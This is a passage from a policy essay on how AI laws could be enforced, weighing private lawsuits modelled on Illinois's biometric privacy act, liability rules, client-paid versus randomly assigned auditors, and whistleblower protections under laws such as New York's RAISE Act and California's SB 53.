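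Firms wouldn't otherwise have made these changes, so the law does constrain them, as this argument requires. The evidence that it constrains ordinary employers is weaker. Many of them now ask workers to sign a consent form before using a fingerprint time clock, but the form may change little about what happens to the fingerprints.

Private lawsuits could strengthen deterrence under the hypothetical law with 10,000 deployers, each of which saves $20,000 by not complying. Suppose each deployer wrongs 500 people a year, with claims of $1,000 each, and a lawsuit settles for a fifth of the total, or $100,000. Breaking the law becomes unprofitable once the yearly chance of a lawsuit passes about 20%, or 4% if the suits win full damages. An agency with four cases could not reach either rate, but a few hundred law firms working for a share of the winnings might.

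#### The case against

The Illinois law also shows that damages can be far out of proportion to the harm. In February 2023 the state supreme court ruled that each scan was a separate violation. A worker who used a fingerprint clock twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years would have 2,500 claims worth at least $1,000 each. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers.

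Legislators responded in August 2024 with an amendment that limits each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. The worker's claim fell from $2.5 million to $1,000. Large employers still face substantial class actions, but lawyers have less reason to sue a business with 20 employees.

Lawyers also take a large share. In the Facebook case they received $97.5 million, while the roughly 1.6 million people who filed claims got a few hundred dollars each. That split is reasonable if the aim is deterrence, since the company pays the same amount either way, but poor if the aim is compensation. Private enforcement is also uneven, because lawyers choose cases where the damages are large and the proof is easy, which in Illinois often meant suits over time clocks. The act exempts state and local government, so nobody can sue the police under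 it.

The Illinois model may be hard to copy for AI because violations are harder to prove. Workers know that they pressed a finger on a scanner and never signed a form, but rejected job applicants rarely have such evidence. Some applicants have sued over hiring software under older laws. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday, which sells such software, to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. But that case needed years of argument before anyone could examine how the software ranked people. A private right to sue would work best alongside duties to give notice and explain decisions, such as those in SB 26-189.

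None of the state AI laws in Colorado, Texas, California or New York lets the people affected sue under it. Companies can still face ordinary negligence lawsuits, because New York's RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that holding AI makers liable was the "best way to guarantee safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

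Liability of that kind helps only after somebody has suffered a loss, and many of the new duties have no obvious victim. Nobody can show that a developer's vague safety framework caused them damages. The EU has the same gap, because its revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being denied a loan by an algorithm.

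### Auditors whom the companies pay

Legislators can also require firms to hire auditors, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for hiring tools. The state comptroller doubted that some of those auditors were independent, which suggests that the city got less checking than it thought.

An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to overlook violations. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, 29% of the audits they checked wrongly reported that a plant met the limit for particles. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had an independent team repeat some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less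 likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports.

The reform needed a public body to hold the money, assign the work and repeat some of the tests, but it did not need many more inspectors. For example, if 10,000 deployers each paid $20,000 for a yearly audit, firms would spend $200 million. If the state repeated one audit in every 100, it would spend $2 million and check 100 firms, far more than the four cases that eight investigators could handle. The saving depends on whether the audits measure the right thing.

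Frontier developers face weaker requirements. The RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to use any, as DWT notes. California legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, and a year later, in September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up a separate system for auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop. Few organisations have the skills to do that work, and many of them already have contracts with the companies they would audit. It is also harder to assign auditors to companies at random when there are five to choose from rather than hundreds.

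### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what inspectors and auditors would miss, such as safeguards that a developer promised but never switched on. Lawsuits by whistleblowers can also recover large sums. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In the year to September 2024, the Justice Department recovered more than $2.9 billion under the act, including over $2.4 billion from suits that whistleblowers had started.

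None of the six AI laws offers a reward like that. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. The RAISE Act has no such protection, as Davis Polk points out. Protection matters because only a few hundred people may understand a developer's safety work well enough to report on it, and the company could often guess who had talked.

Whistleblowers save an agency the cost of finding violations, but not of proving them. Under the False Claims Act, government lawyers investigate every whistleblower suit before deciding whether to join it. In September 2026, Spangler reports, James's office advertised a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development. The unit that will handle RAISE Act cases didn't exist yet, and two months later it had a leader but was still looking for staff.
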